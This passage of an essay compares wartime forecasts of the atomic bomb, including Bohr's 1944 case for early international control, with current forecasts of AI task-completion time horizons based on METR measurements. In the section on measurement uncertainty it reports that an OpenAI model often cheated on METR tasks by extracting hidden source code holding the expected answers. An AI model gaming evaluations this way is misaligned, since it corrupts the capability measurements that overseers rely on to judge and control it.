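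Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The committee added that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

In August 1941, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, made the case to him for a bomb. The Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* quotes his warning that it would be "unforgiveable" to let Germany get ahead and use the weapon to win the war or reverse a defeat. Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives", but he immediately authorised a full-scale effort. On this account, Cherwell overcame Churchill's remaining doubts by warning what a German lead would mean, rather than by proving that the bomb would work.

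### From American doubt to the Manhattan Project

American officials had much the same physics but had reached a different conclusion. Wellerstein told Grace that by about 1941 they thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the US uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

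A draft of the report had also reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, through a liaison office in London. The Department of Energy attributes the report's influence partly to its authors' high standing in Washington. Bush asked a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by Arthur Compton to re-examine the bomb's critical mass and destructive power.

On 6 November 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported to the academy's president that a sufficient mass of uranium-235, brought together quickly, would make an immensely destructive bomb. It called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". This conclusion is close to premise 1, and it came nearly three years before Bohr met Roosevelt. However, the Americans' agreement with the British was not fully independent, because they relied partly on a British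 calculation of the explosion's efficiency.

The committee was much less sure about the size of the bomb, putting the necessary mass between 2 and 100 kg. Fast-neutron measurements on natural uranium were consistent with a fission cross-section for uranium-235 of either 3 barns or 0.5 barns (the modern value is 1.24), and nobody could determine the value without a sample of separated uranium-235. For a bare sphere, the higher cross-section gave a critical mass of 26 kg and the lower one 720 kg. A thick shield that scattered neutrons back would halve the critical radius and cut the mass to an eighth. The committee could not even rule out an explosive made from uranium-238, with a critical mass of about 27 tons.

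It argued that the exact mass, somewhere between 2 and 100 kg, did not matter much because a larger bomb would also destroy more. As in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the conclusion held across the range of plausible inputs, but this time officials could see the range.

The committee estimated that each kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as about 300 tons of TNT, close to the roughly 250 tons per kilogram released at Hiroshima. But it thought the explosion would do only as much damage as 30 tons of TNT per kilogram. Its members had heard that Taylor expected uranium to do as much damage as TNT of the same energy, and they disagreed, though they admitted they had not seen his calculation. Taylor had actually written that a bomb releasing the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT would give a blast like that of 300 to 500 tons.

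They estimated that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, but warned that these figures were only the roughest guesses. They thought that, with all possible effort, bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years. For the time being, they asked for some millions of dollars to test separation equipment, obtain samples of uranium-235 and begin the engineering plans. This work could give the government better evidence before it had to decide on the factories.

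Late in 1942 Bush asked for the factories. He thought success very likely, and forecast a cost of $400 million and bomb production starting around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. Wellerstein dates the real bomb-production programme from this point, because until then most of the work had gone into finding out whether bombs and reactors were feasible. Zaidi and Dafoe date the start of the Manhattan Project a year earlier.

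| Forecast | Expected cost | Actual cost | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | $20 million for the separation plant | At least $870 million | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Over a year and a half late |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | $50–100 million for the separation plant | At least $870 million | Late 1944 to late 1945 | Within the range |
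| Bush, late 1942 | $400 million for the project | About $2 billion | End of 1944 or early 1945 | About half a year late |

Forecasts of when the bomb would be ready were much more accurate than forecasts of its cost, although physics provided neither. This was partly because the Americans could spend more to finish sooner. Barak observes that they chose to save time whenever they had to choose between saving time and saving money, and that they pursued competing methods in parallel in case some failed. A government willing to overspend fivefold can make its forecast of the date come true. Wellerstein attributes the accuracy of Bush's date partly to coincidence, because the project did not go quite as Bush had expected.

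### Why German physicists got no further

Germany had a secret fission project by the end of April 1939, earlier than Britain or the United States. By July 1940 its physicists had worked out that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a bomb. The Americans later named this element plutonium. But the German physicists never built a working reactor, and their programme lost priority during the war.

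Ord describes several mistakes that made a bomb look further away than it was. The evidence suggests the Germans never considered a fast-neutron uranium bomb. They also mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure, and so rejected a material the Americans used successfully. That left them dependent on heavy water, which also slows neutrons but which few plants produced. The main source was in occupied Norway, where the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it. In most of their reactor experiments, the Germans arranged the uranium in layers, which works less well than a lattice of separate pieces. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

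The Germans had no reactor and therefore no plutonium. They also lacked the idea of a fast-neutron bomb, so they had little reason to believe that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. Someone who accepted both limits could sensibly conclude that no country would finish a bomb during the war.

The other programmes made comparable mistakes, but outsiders corrected them. The British explained the fast-neutron bomb to the Americans, who had overlooked it, and the Americans told the British that they had misjudged graphite. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and a material to slow the neutrons. They discovered their mistake only in 1943, through espionage. German physicists had no ally ahead of them in this work, and German spies seem to have learned little.

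This record complicates Barak's claim that the bomb was reasonably easy to predict. A few pages of arithmetic were enough once somebody had asked the right question, but several groups of excellent physicists took years to ask it, and one apparently never did. The British, by contrast, overestimated how readily their rivals would see the possibility. The MAUD Committee warned that its approach would occur to "any capable physicist", and fear of a German bomb helped drive both Allied programmes. Even so, the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German project before the summer of 1944.

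### Do these cases discredit expert doubt?

Several writers on AI risk use this history to argue that experts' denials are unreliable. In *The Precipice*, Ord cites Rutherford, Fermi and the aviation pioneer Wilbur Wright, who flew in 1903 but recalled saying two years earlier that people would not fly for fifty years. Ord draws a fairly modest conclusion, that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but "not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky uses the same cases to support a stronger prediction, that there will be no unmistakable sign of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) before such a system is running. He compares this to the bomb, which most people outside the Manhattan Project learned of from the news about Hiroshima. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also uses the Fermi story.

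*Failures in technology forecasting?* accepts most of Ord's conclusion but disputes the evidence for it. Rutherford's remark prompted the discovery that refuted it, and some have speculated that he was deliberately hiding a potential weapon. Fermi's ten per cent may have been a good estimate, since one in ten events with that probability should happen. Wright told his story about himself seven years after the event and may have embellished it. The surprise at Hiroshima was largely due to military secrecy, whereas companies were doing much of the leading AI research openly when the reply appeared in 2020.

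The reply also objects to how Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples. If experts had made thousands of forecasts about technology and 99% of them were right, a writer looking for failures could still find four good stories. Those stories are therefore very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Three writers use the same few cases, which may even mean that clear failures are hard to find.

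In the comments, one reader argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard weakens the case for trusting experts, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would lead to a discovery. If denials regularly provoked people to refute them, the most confident denials would be the least reliable. The reply's author partly conceded the point but did not expect the effect to be common.

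Another reader said that an expert who calls a ten per cent chance "remote" misleads the public about as badly as one whose estimate is wrong. The author answered that listeners can ask for a number, as someone asked Fermi. This works only when experts are willing to give one. The same reader added that Fermi, one of the best nuclear physicists alive, produced a chain reaction less than four years after thinking it unlikely. Even if ten per cent was a reasonable estimate in 1939, most of the information needed to settle the question was still missing.

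Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that if history contains only about 100 important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so, however the examples were chosen. This argument requires both cases to have been real surprises, which the reply questions. Kokotajlo also doubted that AI research would stay open once the most important advances began.

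Ord's modest conclusion still holds after this exchange, because a few failures are enough to show that an expert's denial is no guarantee, though not that such denials are usually wrong. Tizard's estimate, which is not among the disputed examples, is a clearer failure than Fermi's. He gave a number, so vague wording can't explain the error. If he meant it literally, an event he rated so unlikely should happen about once in 100,000 times. The bomb's success is therefore strong evidence that he was far too confident, but it hardly counts against Fermi's ten per cent.

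## What Bohr argued in 1944 and what he could be sure of

Premise 2 of the objection is that Bohr's case for early planning depended on knowing that the bomb would work. Yet for years Bohr doubted that anyone could build one. According to Ord, he said in 1939 that it could never be done without turning the United States into "one huge factory". By May 1944 he was telling Churchill that the weapon would soon be available. In between, he had learned mostly about engineering and industry rather than the physics of fission.

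### What Bohr believed before October 1943

Bohr made one of the discoveries behind the uranium bomb. In a letter to the *Physical Review* dated 7 February 1939, he argued that slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235, not the common uranium-238. He did not mention weapons in the letter, but according to the science review *Inference*, he knew what his result implied for them.

Late in life, Bohr remembered having been confident from that point on. In *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, a draft letter to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, he wrote that it had been "of course obvious" to him that separating the isotopes could produce a bomb. He added that he had given a public lecture in Birmingham in June 1939 on the effects of such a bomb, and had warned that the technical preparations were so large that nobody knew how long they would take.

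Bohr wrote this draft long after the wartime meeting with Heisenberg that it describes, and he had a motive for stressing how early he had understood that a bomb was possible. The Niels Bohr Archive dates the unsent draft to some time after 1957, when a book containing Heisenberg's version of the meeting came out in Danish. Heisenberg had claimed that Bohr was shocked to hear that a bomb was possible. The intervals Bohr mentions also place the meeting about a year too late. But the draft agrees with the factory remark about where the difficulty lay. In 1939 Bohr thought that enough pure uranium-235 would explode, but he doubted that anyone could obtain enough of it.

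J. Robert Oppenheimer gave a similar account in a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer said that when Bohr went home to Copenhagen in 1939, Bohr did not expect an explosive use of fission soon, because uranium-235 was "formidably hard to separate".

Bohr was right that a bomb would need enormous factories, and when he saw the scale of the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right after all. But he had exaggerated the factories' share of the economy. Ord calculates that at its peak the project took 0.4% of American GDP, 0.2% of the workforce and 0.02% of the land.

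For much of the war Bohr had no way of following the work. Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. In 1941 Heisenberg visited him and left him with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. According to Physics World, which cites his later letters, Bohr realised that the Allies were also working on a bomb only when he escaped to Britain. James Chadwick had written to encourage him to come, but Bohr felt responsible for his institute and for the refugees who depended on him. He left only at the end of September 1943, after learning that the Germans were preparing to arrest him. He crossed to Sweden, and three weeks later the Royal Air Force flew him to England.

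In England, Chadwick told Bohr about the American plants for separating uranium-235 and the reactors for making plutonium. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), Bohr called this news a "revelation". He wrote that physicists had understood the principles in outline before the war, but that it had been "by no means certain whether the task would surpass human resources".

### The argument in six premises

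Bohr began arguing for international control before he left England for the United States late in 1943. He spoke first to Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and then in Washington to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter raised Bohr's ideas with the President early in 1944, and Bohr took an encouraging reply back to London in April. He met Churchill in May and wrote to him on 22 May. He prepared the memorandum of 3 July for Roosevelt, whom he met in late August.

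Bohr wrote the letter to Churchill after their meeting and presented it as a report on the American project. He did not mention the Soviet Union in it, and only hinted at "an eventual competition" and at the need for control. He was more explicit in the July memorandum, which he quoted at length when he went public with his views in 1950. Taken together, the two documents contain six premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the premises of the objection:

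A. Physicists all over the world already know the principles behind the bomb.

B. A weapon far more powerful than any before it "will soon become available".

The project has needed less effort than people might have expected, and its scientists keep finding ways to produce the materials more easily and to increase their effects.

D. Other countries will therefore be able to follow, and the Anglo-American lead will be temporary.

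E. Unless governments agree on control "in due time", a permanent danger may outweigh any advantage that the lead brings.

F. Other governments will welcome an early approach and will cooperate in enforcing control.

| Premise | Kind of foresight it needs | What Bohr had to go on in mid-1944 |
|---|---|---|
| A. The principles are known | None, since it describes the present | Published physics from before the war |
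| B. The weapon is coming soon | Feasibility, date, size of effect | Established theory, and the plants and laboratories he had seen |
| C. Production is getting easier | Spread to rivals, size of effect | Recent progress in one project |
| D. Others will follow | Spread to rivals | A and C, and signs of Soviet interest |
| E. The danger will outweigh the lead | Political consequences | His judgment of how states behave |
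| F. An early approach will succeed | Political consequences | Hope, and the wartime alliance |

Bohr expressed the most confidence in his letter to Churchill, where he contrasted alchemists "groping in the dark in their vain efforts to make gold" with the project's physicists and engineers, who were working "on the basis of firmly established knowledge". The passage gives some support to critics of the AI comparison, since Bohr was saying that his subject differed from guesswork. But he was describing the manufacture of new materials "atom by atom", which mainly means making plutonium in reactors. He did not claim the same kind of knowledge about how the finished weapon would perform, and he could not have claimed it about what other governments would do.

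Premise C was weaker than Bohr made it sound. The effort was small only compared with what he had predicted in 1939, and the project cost far more than early estimates. Bohr also expected the great enterprises of 1943 to look much easier to other nations by 1953 or 1963, but in 1964 Oppenheimer thought this had happened less than Bohr expected.

The phrase about increasing the effects probably refers to thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei. In a shortened version of his lectures in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer said that Bohr learned of this possibility and referred to it discreetly when writing to Churchill, Roosevelt and Anderson. Nobody had a workable design for such a weapon in 1944. If Oppenheimer was right, Bohr was already supporting his case with a speculative capability as well as with the fission bomb, which engineers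 were about to deliver.

The argument depends most on premise F, which physics could not settle. Bohr was sure that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and he knew that the Soviet government would find it hard to accept the openness he wanted. In the July memorandum he argued for trying anyway, because governments could judge one another's sincerity only when they discussed what each would concede. On this view an approach was worth making even to a government whose intentions were unknown, because its answer would reveal something about them. Oppenheimer admired the plan but said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour to suggest that it would have worked.

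### Why he wanted to ask before the test

Bohr wrote a further memorandum on 24 March 1945, again before anyone had tested a bomb. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces passages in which he set out what control would involve. Scientists everywhere would need access to full information about discoveries, and every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the rules. Governments could not have set up such a system in a few weeks, so this part of his reasoning is a lead-time argument.

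He had a second reason for haste. In a passage that Oppenheimer read aloud in his lecture, Bohr wrote that if the two governments postponed the approach "to await further developments", and competitive preparations had meanwhile reached an advanced stage, the offer might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept. So even if control could have been organised overnight, an offer made before the test would have had a better chance of being accepted than one made after it.

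In the same memorandum Bohr wrote that, in their first conversation, the governments would need only to ask what each partner's attitude would be "if the prospects opened up by the progress of physical science" were realised far enough to call for exceptional action. They could discuss the bomb as a hypothetical case, so Stalin's representatives did not have to believe that it would work and Roosevelt's did not have to promise that it would.

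This bears directly on premise 2. Bohr's proposal depended on the bomb being likely, since Roosevelt would hardly have bothered with the question if he had thought the bomb a fantasy, but it did not require certainty. Oppenheimer's summary was also conditional. He said that Bohr expected an enormous change in the world "if it worked", and that Bohr wanted the public told only after governments had reached an understanding and only if an atomic bomb really existed.

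### What was still unsettled in 1944 and 1945

By mid-1944 few people on the project doubted that some kind of atomic bomb was possible. But one of the central measurements was very recent. According to Oppenheimer, physicists learned only in 1943 and 1944 that fission by fast neutrons released enough new neutrons, quickly enough, for an explosion. The National Academy of Sciences had declared its confidence in 1941, two years before those measurements.

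In July 1944, the month of Bohr's memorandum, Los Alamos gave up on a gun design for the plutonium bomb. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that often splits without being hit by a neutron, so the chain reaction would have started before the two pieces of plutonium had come fully together, and the bomb would have fizzled. The remaining option was implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical, but no one had shown that it would work.

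Nine months later, in April 1945, Groves reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring. The bomb would need more material than planned and would yield less per pound. He hoped to have enough material for a test in early July.

Groves was much surer of the uranium gun bomb. He expected the first one around 1 August and did not think it needed a full-scale test. But he expected the second only by the end of the year, and further ones about every sixty days after that. If implosion had failed, the United States would have had one bomb in August 1945 and perhaps a second by the end of the year. That would still have proved Bohr's point about feasibility, but American leaders were counting on a much larger arsenal.

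Bohr could be too relaxed about engineering. Oppenheimer recalled a dispute at Los Alamos over the small neutron source that starts the chain reaction in an implosion bomb. Bohr said that the source posed no difficulty in principle and that nobody could make it wrong. Oppenheimer said that it would have been very easy to make wrong, and that it took the chemist Richard Dodson to make it properly.

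The expected date also kept slipping, as shown by official forecasts that Alex Wellerstein has collected on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In June 1942 Bush and James Conant, the chemist who helped him direct war research, predicted a bomb by early 1944. A year later Bush told Roosevelt to expect it around early January 1945, though the date could still shift either way. By the end of December 1944 the forecast was early August 1945. It had slipped by about nineteen months in two and a half years, partly because the separation plants fell behind. Bush's forecast of late 1942 looks accurate partly because he had already pushed the previous one back by most of a year. When Bohr wrote "soon" in May 1944, the first test was fourteen months away.

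Bohr was also unsure whether the bomb would be powerful enough to change the conditions of war. His first serious question on arriving at Los Alamos was whether it was "really big enough". Oppenheimer later said that he did not know whether it was big enough then, but that it eventually became so. In 1942 Bush and Conant had promised Roosevelt a bomb with the power of several thousand tons of TNT. Just before the Trinity test of July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos were still making guesses that ranged from almost nothing to tens of thousands of tons.

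An explosion near the bottom of that range would have weakened Bohr's argument more than another year's delay would have. He assumed a weapon so destructive that no government could safely leave it uncontrolled, and a bomb equal to a few hundred tons of TNT would have been an expensive alternative to an ordinary air raid. A delay would only have given the diplomats more time.

Officials worded their predictions with some caution to the end. On 25 April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Harry Truman, who had just succeeded Roosevelt, that the United States would "in all probability" complete the weapon within four months (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). The project had already spent most of its budget by then.

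### How soon the Soviet Union would follow

Premise D depends on a forecast about rivals, and experts disagreed about this far more than about the bomb itself. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's document service, they concluded from this that nations might forestall an arms race by exchanging all scientific information freely under an international organisation with unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military facilities throughout the world. Two of the best-informed people in the American government had arrived at something close to Bohr's proposal ten months before the first test.

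Other estimates were much longer. According to a 1945 official memorandum published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the scientists, industrialists and army officers closest to the work had told Stimson they had no doubt that Russia could produce bombs without American help, but thought it would take four to twenty years. Groves is usually associated with the longer estimates.

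The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Bush and Conant's forecast, counted from September 1944, had pointed to late 1947 or 1948, about a year too early. The experts' range, counted from 1945, was right only at its lower limit. Ord reports the common estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years, which suggests a first test in 1950 or 1951 without it. That would still be far closer to four years after 1945 than to twenty. Barak's remark that the United States drastically misjudged the Soviet Union applies to those who expected fifteen or twenty years, but not to Bush and Conant.

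In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written after Hiroshima, Stimson said that whether Russia needed four years or twenty to build a bomb was "not nearly as important" as whether it would then be a cooperative partner. He accepted that approaching the Soviets early meant gambling on their good faith and might bring their first bomb a little sooner.

Bohr was right about the long run, but the best timing for the offer depended on how long the American monopoly would last. A president who expected it to last four years had to act almost immediately, while one who expected twenty could reasonably use it to settle the peace first and discuss control later. Among forecasts, the twenty-year estimate was therefore a better reason to reject Bohr's advice than doubts about the bomb.

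Bohr had some evidence of his own about the Soviet Union. In April 1944 the Soviet embassy in London gave him a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, an old acquaintance, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems, and he sent a friendly reply without accepting. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* states that he was aware the Russians had known about the American project since 1942. Oppenheimer described only an inference from Kapitza's invitation, which is weaker evidence.

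The Soviets did know. Ord records that John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent them a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and that by early 1942 several spies had told them that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. They were slow to act on this, and in 1943 their programme still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

### Why Churchill and Roosevelt refused

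Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. According to Oppenheimer, Cherwell had done nothing to prepare Churchill, he and Churchill bickered, and Bohr could hardly speak. Churchill's objection was about secrecy and power. He had already been displeased when Anderson asked to widen discussion of the bomb within the British government, and Ord describes him as opposed to any public concession by Britain or the United States, above all to the Soviets.

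Roosevelt was friendlier in person, and Bohr came away from their talk in August enormously encouraged. (Ord has Roosevelt being persuaded first and then sending Bohr on to Churchill. In fact only Frankfurter had spoken to the President before Bohr saw Churchill.) Within a month Roosevelt had sided with Churchill. At his home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, agreed on three points, using the British code name for the bomb project:

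1. They would not accept the suggestion of informing the world with a view to international control. They would keep the matter secret, and when a bomb was "finally available" they might perhaps use it against Japan after mature consideration.
2. Britain and the United States would continue their full collaboration after Japan's defeat, unless both agreed to end it.
3. Officials would look into Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

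The first point rejected a proposal Bohr had not made. He wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, and thought the public should hear about the bomb only later. Oppenheimer attributed the refusal to a misunderstanding. But a better explanation probably would not have changed the outcome, because Churchill objected to telling the Soviets at least as strongly as to telling the public.

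Neither leader raised doubts about feasibility in this document, and they wrote "when" the bomb was available, not "if". But the text is only three paragraphs long, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting says the editors found no official papers from the Hyde Park discussions beyond the few they printed. The two men may have said things that neither wrote down.

*Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), a fuller source from the same week, supports the same conclusion. It describes a meeting on 22 September, when Roosevelt called Bush and Cherwell to the White House. The President was "very much disturbed in regard to security". He wanted to know how much Bohr had been told, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. He then talked about sharing the work with Britain after the war, commercial uses and the need for legislation. In Bush's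 record, nobody suggested that the bomb might fail.

Bush's memorandum also shows how garbled Bohr's ideas had become by the time they reached officials. Bush believed that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by jointly controlling the weapon. The last of these is nearly the reverse of what Bohr had written in July. Bush himself feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he didn't say so because Cherwell was in the room.

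Suspicion of Bohr himself did not last. The next day Bush and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). In a further memorandum to Conant on 25 September, reproduced by Atomic Archive, Bush complained that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through". But Bohr never regained access to the President. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt had read the March memorandum.

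July 1945 offers a better test of whether doubts about the bomb had held the leaders back. In June a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer, recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future before deciding to use the bomb, and Stimson's advisory committee agreed that this should happen at the Potsdam conference. The Trinity test succeeded on 16 July, in time for the conference. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan, and did not mention control. Churchill opposed a serious discussion, Secretary of State James Byrnes opposed any discussion at all, and Stimson had lost his nerve after seeing the Red Army. If uncertainty about feasibility had been the main obstacle, a successful test should have removed it. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had a new president by then,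 but Churchill's position had not changed.

### Did Bohr wait for certainty?

People who reject Bohr as a precedent can argue that he kept his political ideas to himself while the bomb was speculative and came forward once he had heard about the factories. He understood the principle of the bomb in February 1939 and spoke publicly about its effects that June, but his own 1950 account of his efforts for international control begins only with his arrival in England in 1943. On this reading, someone who warns about a capability that nobody knows how to build could not cite him as a precedent.

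The other reading is that he lacked information and a way to reach Allied governments. From April 1940 he lived under German occupation, cut off from any Allied minister who could have acted on a proposal. His argument was that the leading powers should offer the Soviet Union a share in their work, and until October 1943 he did not know that the Allies had a project to share. Once he knew, he took his ideas to Anderson before crossing the Atlantic.

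Bohr's actions in 1944 and 1945 count against the first reading in its strict form, because he did not wait for certainty. He began his campaign while he was still asking whether the bomb was big enough. He kept it up while implosion was failing, and he urged the two governments to speak to Stalin before the test, although waiting a few more months would have settled the main technical question.

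A weaker version of the claim, that Bohr waited until the bomb was probable, could still be true. He learned in the same few weeks that the bomb was likely to work and that he could reach the people in charge of it, so his behaviour after October 1943 cannot show which of the two led him to act. The only period that could help separate them is the fourteen months between his letter to the *Physical Review* and the invasion of Denmark, when he was free and famous and thought a bomb possible in principle but very far off. He seems not to have asked any government during those months to plan for its control. That is some evidence that a remote possibility was not enough to make him act, though no government then had a lead in atomic weapons that it could have offered to share.

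## Forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive

Wartime forecasts of when the atomic bomb would be ready relied on engineers' estimates of how long particular factories would take to build and how much they would produce. AI forecasters have no comparable production schedule, because developers often don't know what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it. Some extend a trend in measured performance, and others ask experts or people with a good forecasting record what they expect.

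### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the human time for tasks where it has no reliable measurement. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure.

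METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes. The same curve implies an 80% time horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

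The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the work takes people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. METR compares the professionals it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project they are joining, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours.

The horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise the trend by its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have sped up from 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

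### Extrapolating to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 times

The date then depends on which doubling time the forecaster chooses:

| Doubling time | Models behind the trend | Months from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 11 | Early 2027 |
| 131 days | Released since 2023 | 16 | Mid-2027 |
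| 196 days | Released since 2019 | 24 to 25 | Early 2028 |

All three dates are earlier than the original forecast. One of the paper's main authors recalled in a January 2026 METR note that its extrapolation reached a time horizon of one working month in 2030.

A later measurement provides a rough test of these trends. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI launched Astra seven months after Opus 4.6 came out. Over that period, the 89-day trend predicts growth from 12 hours to about 62, the 131-day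 trend to 36 and the 196-day trend to 25. If a working week is 40 hours, the 131-day trend came closest, though METR had changed its tasks in between. If the horizon keeps doubling at the new rate from Astra's level, it will reach a working month around April 2027.

A second measure gives a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which by this rule means one doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both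 depend heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, whose scores can depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's own software and 62.7% with the neutral version.

### How far the measurement wavers

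METR's hardest case was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR (2026) normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

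If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, these results imply that it will reach one working month in about eleven months, will do so in less than four months, or has already done so. METR considered none of the results robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores and partly from the long-term trend. METR therefore relied on the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested it.

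Even without cheating, the result depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. The horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if analysts leave out the tasks METR has made public. It drops to 9 hours if they count the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. In the second case, better performance lowers the score because removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper.

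The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours, so any claim about tasks that take a working month went well beyond the data.

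Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times came from a small, biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

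### Is this as robust as the conclusion of 1940?

When growth is exponential, even a large error in the starting point shifts the forecast date only modestly. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12, AI systems would reach a working-month horizon one doubling later, which is three months on the fast trend and six and a half on the slow one. If METR had overestimated the horizon 77-fold, as badly as Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass, the date would be 6.3 doublings later, or between one and a half and three and a half years. A forecast that AI systems will reach a working month on these tasks by the mid-2030s would still hold after an error that large, provided the trend continues.

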